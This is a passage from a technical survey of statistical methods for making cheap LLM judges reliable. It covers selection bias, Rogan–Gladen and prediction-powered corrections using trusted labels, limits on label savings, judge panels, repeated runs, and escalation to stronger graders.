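Xu and colleagues checked their method by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. Adding tasks also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

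The error can grow when developers reuse the same items for a series of choices. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 test items, the gap was one to five points.

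Rescoring the finalists on fresh items removes the advantage they got from past luck. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points. Choosing between close finalists therefore requires a larger fresh set.

The fresh items also need a better grader, because a cheap judge's finalists tend to be the systems its bias favours, and the same bias would favour them on new items. Rescoring only the three finalists instead of all sixteen candidates avoids about four fifths of the expensive grading. The best of the three new scores will again be slightly too high, but by less, because there are fewer candidates and the new scores are more precise. The main risk is that the cheap judge has left the best system off the shortlist, since rescoring the finalists cannot bring it back.

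### The right order with the wrong gap

A buyer often needs to know how much better the winner is, for instance to decide whether it is worth a higher price. A grader can get the order right but the size of the gap wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) gives a small example. A decompiler turns a finished program back into source code, but the result is hard to read because the original names and comments are gone. A language model then rewrites it with descriptive names and explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human rater scored 20 pairs of raw and rewritten code for overall usefulness, from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

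| Rater | Raw code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The human and the judge each preferred the rewritten version in at least 18 of the 20 pairs, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77. But the gap between the judge's ratings of the raw and rewritten code was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mainly because the judge gave the raw code much lower marks. The human rated the raw code fairly useful and the rewritten code good, while the judge rated the raw code almost useless.

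The human rater may also be wrong. The rater was a volunteer with no experience in analysing compiled programs. When some pairs were repeated, the volunteer gave the same rating only a quarter of the time. Asjad therefore treats the result as a disagreement between two unvalidated raters. The difference in gaps was consistent, though, appearing in 17 of the 20 pairs.

The judge's error, if it is one, widens the gap between models, whereas a pass/fail grader with equal error rates always shrinks it. A judge that gives ratings can also widen the gap, by using more of the scale than people do. An evaluator can't tell from a rank correlation whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

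### Passing or failing a system

The absolute score matters when a system has to reach a pass mark. The judge in Lee and colleagues' example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so a system that is truly 90% accurate gets an expected score of 0.6 × 90% + 30% = 84%. If the developer requires a score of 90%, this system will probably fail, and even a flawless one has an expected score of only 90%. The developer needs some trusted labels to convert the requirement to the judge's scale. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a statistical test that does this, using a small human-labelled set to decide what failure rate under the judge is low enough to certify a system.

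A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't show how lenient or harsh the judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Students wrote the essays, but grading them is similar to grading language model outputs. All twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it.

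At a pass mark of 600, one cheap judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed 56% of all essays despite passing human scores. Correcting its average error with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, because a constant correction can't fix disagreements about individual essays. The human scores came from online practice platforms and also contain errors. Sunkavalli used a set of English essays scored by two trained raters, with one rater's scores as the reference. The uncorrected judges wrongly failed 11% to 86% of all essays, while the other rater wrongly failed 4%.

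Such corrections help with pass marks but usually not with choosing a winner. If a correction only stretches or shifts the scale, the same answer still has the highest score. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 correction methods, and 14 significantly reduced the judges' errors, but the median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. When Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores while preserving their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

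## How far can trusted labels correct a cheap grader?

An evaluator with some trusted labels for each system can do more than rescale the grader's scores, because the labels show how the grader errs on each one. Evaluators usually either estimate the grader's error rates and use them to infer the true score from the grader's score, or measure its average error and adjust the score by that amount.

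### Working back from the error rates

In the error model for pass/fail grading, a grader with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* gives an expected score of *Ja* + (1 − *c*). Solving for the true accuracy *a* gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat a = \frac{\text{observed score} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

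Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% passes 70% of a system's answers. The corrected estimate of the system's accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.70, or 71.4%. If 71.4% of the answers are right, the judge passes 90% of those (64.3% of all answers) and 20% of the wrong ones (5.7% of all answers), which adds up to the observed 70%.

Lee and colleagues proposed this estimator for language-model judges in November 2025, with an interval that allows for the uncertainty in the error rates. The variance is roughly

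$$\text{Var}(\hat a) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{a^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

where *p* is the observed score on *n* judged items, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labelled outputs that are truly good and truly bad. More judging shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the labels, and a low *J* inflates all three.

With 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the estimate in the example has a 95% margin of error of 7.7 points. Unlimited judging would reduce that to 6.6, but averaging the 200 labels alone would give 6.3, so using the judge makes the estimate worse.

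Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats the labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, it can't do so at any true accuracy unless both are above about 85%. If both are 90%, it does so only for systems with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

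The correction removed most of the bias. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six Arena systems from trusted labels for a tenth of the battles and GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, and their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate most systems.

Their paper also mentions an unusually favourable case, where about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge's specificity is 70% and the observed score is 30%, which is what the judge would give a system that is always wrong. The estimate is therefore zero, and the interval can't extend below it. With the same judge and an observed score of 50%, the formula requires nearly 900 labels.

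### Adding back the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the error rates. The evaluator has the grader score everything, gets trusted labels for a random sample, and adds the grader's average error on that sample to its score on the rest.

Suppose that the judge passes 70% of the 1,000 unlabelled answers and 68% of the 200 labelled ones, and that people pass 70% of the labelled ones. The judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is two points too low, so PPI adds two points to its rate on the unlabelled answers and estimates 72%. The labels alone would have given 70%. The PPI estimate is higher because the judge passed a smaller share of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average.

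How far to trust that suggestion depends on the judge, and a later version called PPI++ adds a weight λ for it:

$$\hat a = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar g_{\text{rest}} - \bar g_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here *y* is the trusted verdict, *g* is the grader's, and a bar marks an average. With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the labels. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

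$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,g)}{(1+m/n)\,\text{Var}(g)}$$

for *m* labelled and *n* unlabelled items. For the judge in the example it is 0.57, so the estimate becomes 70% + 0.57 × 2%, or 71.1%. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the labelled items.

The formulas of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these 95% margins for this judge with 200 labels:

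| Method | 1,000 judged items | Unlimited judged items |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.3 points | ±6.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.7 points | ±6.6 points |
| PPI | ±5.7 points | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±4.5 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. For pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight λ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Plain PPI can still do worse than the labels alone if the judge is poor, because it gives the judge's noisy verdicts full weight. PPI++ avoids this by moving λ towards zero.

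An evaluator can also plan how many trusted labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas that reduce to the ordinary ones when the grader is uninformative. Treating a grader's verdicts as trusted labels makes a study look more powerful than it is and leads to samples that are too small.

### Labels from somewhere else

PPI assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the ones being scored. Suppose the evaluator instead reuses labels from an older system that is only 50% accurate. The judge in the example would pass 55% of that system's answers, overestimating its accuracy by five points. Subtracting five points from the new system's 70% pass rate gives 65%, although its true accuracy is 71.4%.

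Rogan–Gladen still gives 71.4% here, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many answers are right. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the evaluated system's accuracy at 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased among the methods they compared, which is their main reason for preferring it despite its higher variance. The method would let an evaluator measure a judge once and correct its scores for every later system.

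But the simulation assumed that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the judge also responds to a system's style or typical mistakes, the old rates are wrong for the new system.

Corrections also transfer poorly between tasks. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) trained an adjustment that makes a judge's ratings match the distribution of human ratings, and tested how well it transferred between seven benchmarks with five-point scales. The average error was 0.47 on the benchmark the adjustment was trained for and 0.85 on a new one. On new benchmarks, the adjusted judge was still more accurate on average than the unadjusted judge, but some transfers made it worse.

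### Reusing one system's error rates for another

In May 2026, Fiedler examined what happens when evaluators use the same error rates to correct two systems and then compare them. The term with *c* cancels, and the corrected gap is

$$\hat a_A - \hat a_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

As long as *J* is positive, the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw gap. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates therefore can't fix a reversed order, and it makes a gap in the wrong direction look larger.

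The judge in the earlier example, which ranked two systems in the wrong order, scored the better one, A, at 80.0% and B at 80.7%. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A leaves A at 80.0% and raises B to 80.9%.

If an evaluator corrects system A with B's rates, the bias in A's estimate is

$$\frac{a_A\,(s_A - s_B) - (1-a_A)(c_A - c_B)}{J_B}$$

Dividing by *J* magnifies any difference between the systems' error rates. In Fiedler's simulation, the true gap between the systems was five points, and *J* was 0.3 for one system and up to 0.6 for the other. When *J* differed most, the correction that used the same error rates for both systems was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with labels from each system produced intervals that contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

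Fiedler found a more extreme result with real answers, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether each model's reasoning, shown without its final answer, led to the correct option. The answer key supplied trusted labels for a third of the questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the remaining questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points. The table gives the estimated lead with 95% intervals.

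| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each system's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each system's own labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

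Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, so its raw verdicts favoured Qwen. Dividing the 12.7-point gap by Qwen's *J* of 0.38 produced a confident 33-point lead for Qwen, the worse system. Using the grader's rates on Gemma 3's own answers removed the false confidence, but *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, which made the interval too wide to be useful.

PPI++ picked the right winner but overestimated its lead, with intervals that exclude the true value. Fiedler attributes the error to poor judge quality. An unlucky draw of labelled questions seems at least as likely, because PPI++ gives little weight to a weak judge and so relies almost entirely on the labels. Its estimates were nearly the same with both judges, which is consistent with an unlucky draw.

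Testing whether a judge's error rates differ between systems doesn't always reveal the problem. On the maths questions, Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen was only 0.3 points. For both judges, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, so shared rates seemed acceptable. Yet correcting with shared rates gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. PPI++ estimated the gap at less than a point, and its intervals included the true value.

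A correction can also make a comparison less accurate when the grader's errors happen to cancel. On law questions, both systems were right about a third of the time, but Mistral Large scored them at about 70%. It overrated both by almost the same amount, so the raw gap between them was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. After the shared correction, the estimated gap was 12.6 points, though with a very wide interval.

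Reusing labels with PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ remains unbiased with another system's labels only if λ is set to 1/*J*, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. An evaluator comparing two systems therefore needs labels for both, which removes much of the reduction in labeling expected from sharing error rates.

### The most that labels and a judge can save

The value of a grader in PPI++ depends on its correlation with the truth. With unlimited judged items, the grader's average is known exactly and only the *m* labelled items add noise. The variance of the estimate is then

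$$\frac{1}{m}\text{Var}(y-\lambda g) = \frac{1}{m}\left[\text{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,g) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(g)\right]$$

The best weight is Cov(*y*, *g*)/Var(*g*). Substituting it, with ρ for the correlation between *y* and *g*, gives

$$\frac{\text{Var}(y)}{m}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

The labels alone have a variance of Var(*y*)/*m*, so adding the grader makes each label count as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, and the evaluator can reach the same precision with a fraction ρ² fewer labels. In the running example, ρ² is 0.48, so 200 labels with the grader can be as precise as at most 382 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the grader as a black box can do better.

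A judge can agree with the truth often and still save no labels. For example, if a system is 90% accurate and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no bias, but its correlation with the truth, ρ, is zero. The evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero, so they have to measure it, which takes as many labels as measuring the system's accuracy directly.

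Dorner and colleagues then ask how large ρ² can be when the judge is no better at judging than the system is at the task. They assume the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly (its accuracy, *a*).

The argument starts by replacing each verdict with *t*, the probability that an output with that verdict is truly good. For a pass/fail judge this doesn't change the size of the correlation. The average squared error of *t* is E[*t*(1 − *t*)]. Its expected agreement with the truth, counting probabilities as partial credit, is

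$$S = E\left[t^2 + (1-t)^2\right] = 1 - 2E\left[t(1-t)\right]$$

The squared error is therefore (1 − *S*)/2. The variance of the truth is *a*(1 − *a*), so

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1-S}{2a(1-a)}$$

Under the condition above, *S* is no higher than *a* either. Then 1 − *S* is at least 1 − *a*, and

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \frac{1}{2a} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The judge can at most double the value of each label, so the number of labels falls by at most half.

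An example close to the limit shows why. Suppose a system answers correctly 95% of the time, and a judge grades correctly 95% of the time and catches every wrong answer. The judge's only errors are then correct answers marked wrong. The judge fails 10% of the answers, and half of those are correct. Even this judge, which makes the least harmful kind of error, saves only 47% of the labels.

The limit is much lower in the worst case described earlier, where the judge answers each two-option question itself and the system is right wherever the judge is right. In that case, ρ² is at most 1/9, so the judge saves no more than 11%.

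In tests with models from 2024, using a model as a judge usually saved well under half of the trusted labels. On MMLU, the maximum gain stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain stayed below two even in cases where the judge was better than the system it judged, such as GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the maximum gain came close to two for some systems but never exceeded it.

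Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for stronger systems. Treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately rarely raised a subject's gain above two. The same bound applies to human graders, so crowd workers who are less reliable than the system being evaluated do little to reduce the number of expert labels needed.

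### When checking is easier than solving

If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the system, the factor-of-two limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that errs a quarter as often as the system could make each trusted label as useful as up to eight labels without the judge, though the actual gain may be much smaller.

This is common on hard tasks, especially if the judge has an answer key or a good reference answer. The table shows the largest possible saving for a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

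| System's true accuracy | Labels saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 99% | 14% |

The judge is the same in every row, but it becomes less useful as the system improves. When the system is 99% accurate, most of the answers the judge marks wrong are correct. A cheap judge therefore saves less on a benchmark where the best systems get nearly everything right than on a new, difficult one.

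If the judge relies on an answer key, the evaluator has to set the cost of writing the key against this saving.

### Correcting the gap between two systems

To compare two systems, an evaluator can apply PPI++ directly to the gap between their scores. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) replace *y* with the difference between the two systems' human scores on the same item, and *g* with the difference between their automatic scores. The share of labels saved is then the squared correlation between these differences.

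Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and propose using the average to choose a grader. A value of 0.4 means the grader saves about 40% of the human labels. The measure ignores the sign of the correlation, because even a grader that tends to score the worse answer higher is useful once this has been detected from the labels. On six datasets from the WMT machine translation evaluations, they found that scoring both systems on the same items was generally more efficient than scoring them on different items.

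A judge can save a much smaller share of the trusted labels when measuring the gap between two systems than when measuring one system's score. Take the earlier near tie, where A is 80% accurate, B is 78%, and they differ in correctness on 12% of items. A judge that grades 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly could save up to 53% of the labels needed to measure A's accuracy. For the gap, if its errors on the two answers are independent, it could save only 30%, reducing the labels needed per system from 2,350 to about 1,650. The saving is smaller because A and B are both right or both wrong on the other 88% of items, where any difference between the judge's grades is noise.

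Dorner and colleagues point out that ranking more than two systems this way may not produce a consistent order, because the best weight differs from pair to pair and so a system gets a slightly different estimate in each comparison. Using one estimate per system avoids this but loses some precision.

### Intervals for a system without labels

Developers often want to place a new system before anyone has labelled its answers. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, predict the rating that a system would get from Chatbot Arena's voters, using only a judge's verdicts on that system and human votes on others:

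1. The judge compares the new system's replies with those of several other systems. It scores each reply from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders, and *d* is the average difference.
2. A formula turns the difference into a probability of winning, 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). The program fits β to human votes on other systems.
3. A Bradley–Terry model turns these probabilities into a rating.
4. For systems that already have a human rating, the program divides the error in the judge-based rating by its standard error. It finds a value *q* large enough to cover about 90% of the results.
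5. The new system's interval is its judge-based rating plus or minus *q* times its own standard error.

The last two steps are a form of *conformal prediction*, which bases the width of an interval on past errors rather than on a model of what causes them. The standard error covers only the noise from a limited number of battles, and *q* widens the interval to allow for disagreement between the judge and the voters.

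Kargi and Salinas tested the method with eight judges on 55 systems. When they recorded each verdict as a win, loss or tie, the average error was 45.9 Elo points, because the judges exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak systems. Recording verdicts as probabilities instead reduced the error to 17.9 points, because a narrow preference no longer counted as much as a clear one. The ranking of the systems hardly changed.

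For the intervals, they used 27 systems to set *q* and tested the result on the other 28. With so few systems, *q* is the second-largest of the 27 scaled errors. Depending on the judge, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time and were typically 74 to 143 points wide. Only 34 points separate first and fifteenth place on Arena's leaderboard, so a judge-based interval can show roughly where a new system belongs but can't order the leaders.

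The 90% guarantee also holds only on average, and only if the new system is like a random draw from the systems used to set *q*. This may not be true of a system that has a new style or is stronger than all of those systems. The method also doesn't remove a judge's preference for related models. Kargi and Salinas advise rechecking the calibration whenever the systems or prompts change.

### Can verdicts alone determine the order?

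An evaluator with no trusted labels for any system can't measure the judge's error rates. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that whether unlimited verdicts would still determine the systems' true order depends on how many grades the judge can give.

A judge that gives pass/fail verdicts ranks systems correctly if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system, as in the error model, although the systems' true accuracies remain unknown. If each judge's error rates differ only for its own model, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four systems.

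With three or more grades, the order may be impossible to determine even if the judge treats all systems alike. Suppose that a judge labels 100 answers from each of two systems as wrong, partly right or right, worth 0, 1 and 2 points:

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, judge's verdicts | 10 | 60 | 30 | 1.20 |
| System Y, judge's verdicts | 31 | 21 | 48 | 1.17 |
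| System X, if the judge marks down a quarter of right answers | 10 | 50 | 40 | 1.30 |
| System Y, if the judge marks down a quarter of right answers | 31 | 5 | 64 | 1.33 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, X is better. If it marks a quarter of fully right answers as only partly right, Y is better. Both assumptions fit the verdicts exactly. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help to choose between them, but trusted labels for a few dozen right answers would.

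Asking the judge only whether an answer is fully right avoids this ambiguity, but it makes equal error rates harder to achieve. A judge is more likely to pass an answer that is almost right than one that is completely wrong, so it would favour a system whose wrong answers are mostly almost right.

Vossler and colleagues recommend ranking systems under a range of assumptions about the judge and reporting how much the ranking changes. They tested a Bayesian method for this on five benchmarks. On the hard science questions of GPQA, its 95% intervals contained a system's true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary bootstrap intervals. On Omni-MATH, which uses three grades, its intervals contained the true rank 56% of the time when they assumed equal error rates and 90% when they allowed the rates to differ widely.

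## Do panels, repeated runs and escalation make cheap grading more reliable?

Trusted labels for every system are expensive, so evaluators also try to make automatic graders more reliable. They can run one judge several times on the same question, have several judges vote, or send uncertain items to a better grader. Repeated runs remove only the random variation in one judge's verdicts. A panel can also cancel errors that differ from judge to judge. Escalation can correct errors that the better grader doesn't make, provided the cheap grader's verdicts on those items are detectably uncertain.

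### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much a judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the same comparison. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common one. Most of the variation came from 15 unstable questions, which averaged 23.6%, while the other 14 averaged 2.9%. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons would probably vary less.

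A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The table shows how many runs a majority vote needed to do better.

| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable ones | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable ones | 15 | more than 50 |

The reference here is the judge's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is correct. If a judge picks the better answer in 80% of its runs, a majority of three runs picks it 89.6% of the time. If it picks the better answer in only 40% of its runs, voting lowers that to 35.2%.

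Repeated runs do not remove the effect of the prompt or the choice of judge. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, reduced the variation to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to technical variation in OpenAI's service, but some of it may come from the order of the two answers, which also changed at random between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which kept the input identical, Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero still had an average flip rate of 6.4% over ten runs on 50 prompts. The same system won overall in every run because the changes mostly cancelled out.

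For a ranking, new items are usually a better purchase than repeats. With *n* items and *k* runs on each, the variance of a system's average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{k}\right)$$

In Yagubyan's pointwise test, about 45% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs. At that level, unlimited runs on the same items would reduce the margin of error by 26%, while doubling the items would reduce it by 29%. Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because pairing cancels out the difficulty of the items but not the judge's noise. They are also useful when an evaluator has no more items to add.

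### How much does a panel add?

Suppose that three judges are each right on 80% of items. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three judges are each right on 80% of items and all make their errors on the same items, the majority is also right on 80%, so paying for the second and third judges adds no accuracy. The panel can even do worse than its members. If exactly two judges err whenever any of them does, the majority is wrong on 30% of items and right on only 70%.

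Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people supplied the reference for each pair. With φ for the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

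independent votes. In Kohli's main test φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates on items of similar difficulty, and their majority was right on about 94%. On two other datasets, the real panel was 14 and 8 points less accurate than independent voting. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

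A third of the items were the ones the 100 people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow majority. Such disagreements can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli also found only two effective votes on RewardBench, where the judges chose between two responses.

The best single judge matched the panel on the main dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. But an evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge is best. On the main dataset, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, so using a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad judge.

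Majority voting is also a poor rule when all the judges are too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that passed over 96% of correct outputs but failed fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Majority voting helped only marginally, so the centre proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output. For three independent judges with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, the arithmetic is:

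| Rule | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs failed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 96% | 25% | 0.21 |
| Majority of three | 99.5% | 16% | 0.15 |
| Any judge can fail an output | 88% | 58% | 0.46 |

Under majority rule, two lenient judges outvote the one that detected the mistake. A veto helps less if the judges miss the same mistakes. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a correction fitted to human labels for five systems did better than any panel, and its largest error was half that of the best panel.

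### Choosing a jury for each item

Human labels can also improve the panel itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Who Judges the Judge?*, 2025) reasoned that a judge may be reliable on short, simple texts but unreliable on long technical ones. They had ten models score summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, and compared the scores with human ratings. For each judge, they trained a small program to predict whether its score would be close to the human one, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic.

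For each new item, the method picks the judges it predicts will be most reliable and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability. Its scores agreed more closely with human ratings (measured by Kendall's tau) than those of single judges or fixed juries, including juries whose weights also came from human ratings. In two tests of jury size, about five to eight judges worked best.

This result is more favourable than Kohli's, perhaps because a judge's weight can change from item to item. But the method needs human ratings for training, and its test items were a random fifth of the collections that also supplied the training items, so it may work less well on a new kind of text or a system with an unfamiliar style. The tau measures agreement on single outputs, so the gain when ranking systems could be smaller or larger.

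### What does agreement between judges show?

Evaluators often cite agreement between judges as evidence that a ranking is sound. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 23 models answer 74 written questions from Brazil's exams for new magistrates. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers using the official marking guides. Kendall's tau between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.897, which means that any two judges ordered at most about 13 of the 253 pairs of models differently.

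Any one of these judges alone would therefore have given much the same ranking. We don't know whether a human examiner would have too, because no people graded the answers. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may reward long or formal answers, or miss subtle legal errors. Removing any one judge hardly changed the ranking, but that test can't reveal a bias shared by all four. The judges also gave nearly full marks to answers that GPT-5.2 wrote with access to the marking guides. They can evidently recognise an answer that covers the required points, but that is easier than finding a legal mistake in one that appears to cover them.

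Averaging the four judges' scores reduced the effect of each judge's quirks. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own answers 7.43 out of 10, while the other three judges gave them an average of 6.81. That excess of 0.62 shrinks to 0.16 in the four-judge average.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model's repeated answers are more likely to match the answer key when they agree with each other. Students on a graduate course had GPT-4.1 models answer hard science and maths questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. The models were answering questions rather than grading other models' work, but evaluators rely on agreement in the same way for both. Spearman correlations between agreement and correctness were only 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the results for the science questions. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of a model's answers to a question were the same.

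| Model | Questions with high agreement | Share of those with a wrong majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers across repeated runs, but it was wrong on almost half of the questions it answered consistently. Consistency was a better sign of correctness for the mid-sized model, especially when it reasoned before answering. In a simulation, stopping once the answers had converged cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate.

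Agreement between models from different companies wasn't much better evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 science questions. They gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those 15, about twice as many as chance would produce.

Newer models show the same pattern. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, for instance reworded or with the options reordered. Questions that a model answered almost the same way every time accounted for 60% of all wrong answers. Keeping only the consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The two models shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would have if their errors were independent.

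How far unanimous judges can be trusted also depends on the reference they are checked against. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they all agreed, while Arena's voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges only about 61% of the time. Han and Kim's two best judges each reached one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one. Disagreement is often more useful, since it shows that at least one judge is wrong and the item deserves a closer look.

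### Escalating doubtful items

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this idea into a procedure with a statistical guarantee:

1. A cheap judge gives each item a verdict and a confidence.
2. On separate items with human labels, the evaluator starts with a very strict confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, they calculate how often people disagree with the verdicts above the threshold and add a margin for sampling error. They stop before the total exceeds the disagreement they are willing to accept.
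3. On new items, the evaluator accepts verdicts above the threshold and sends the rest to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold.
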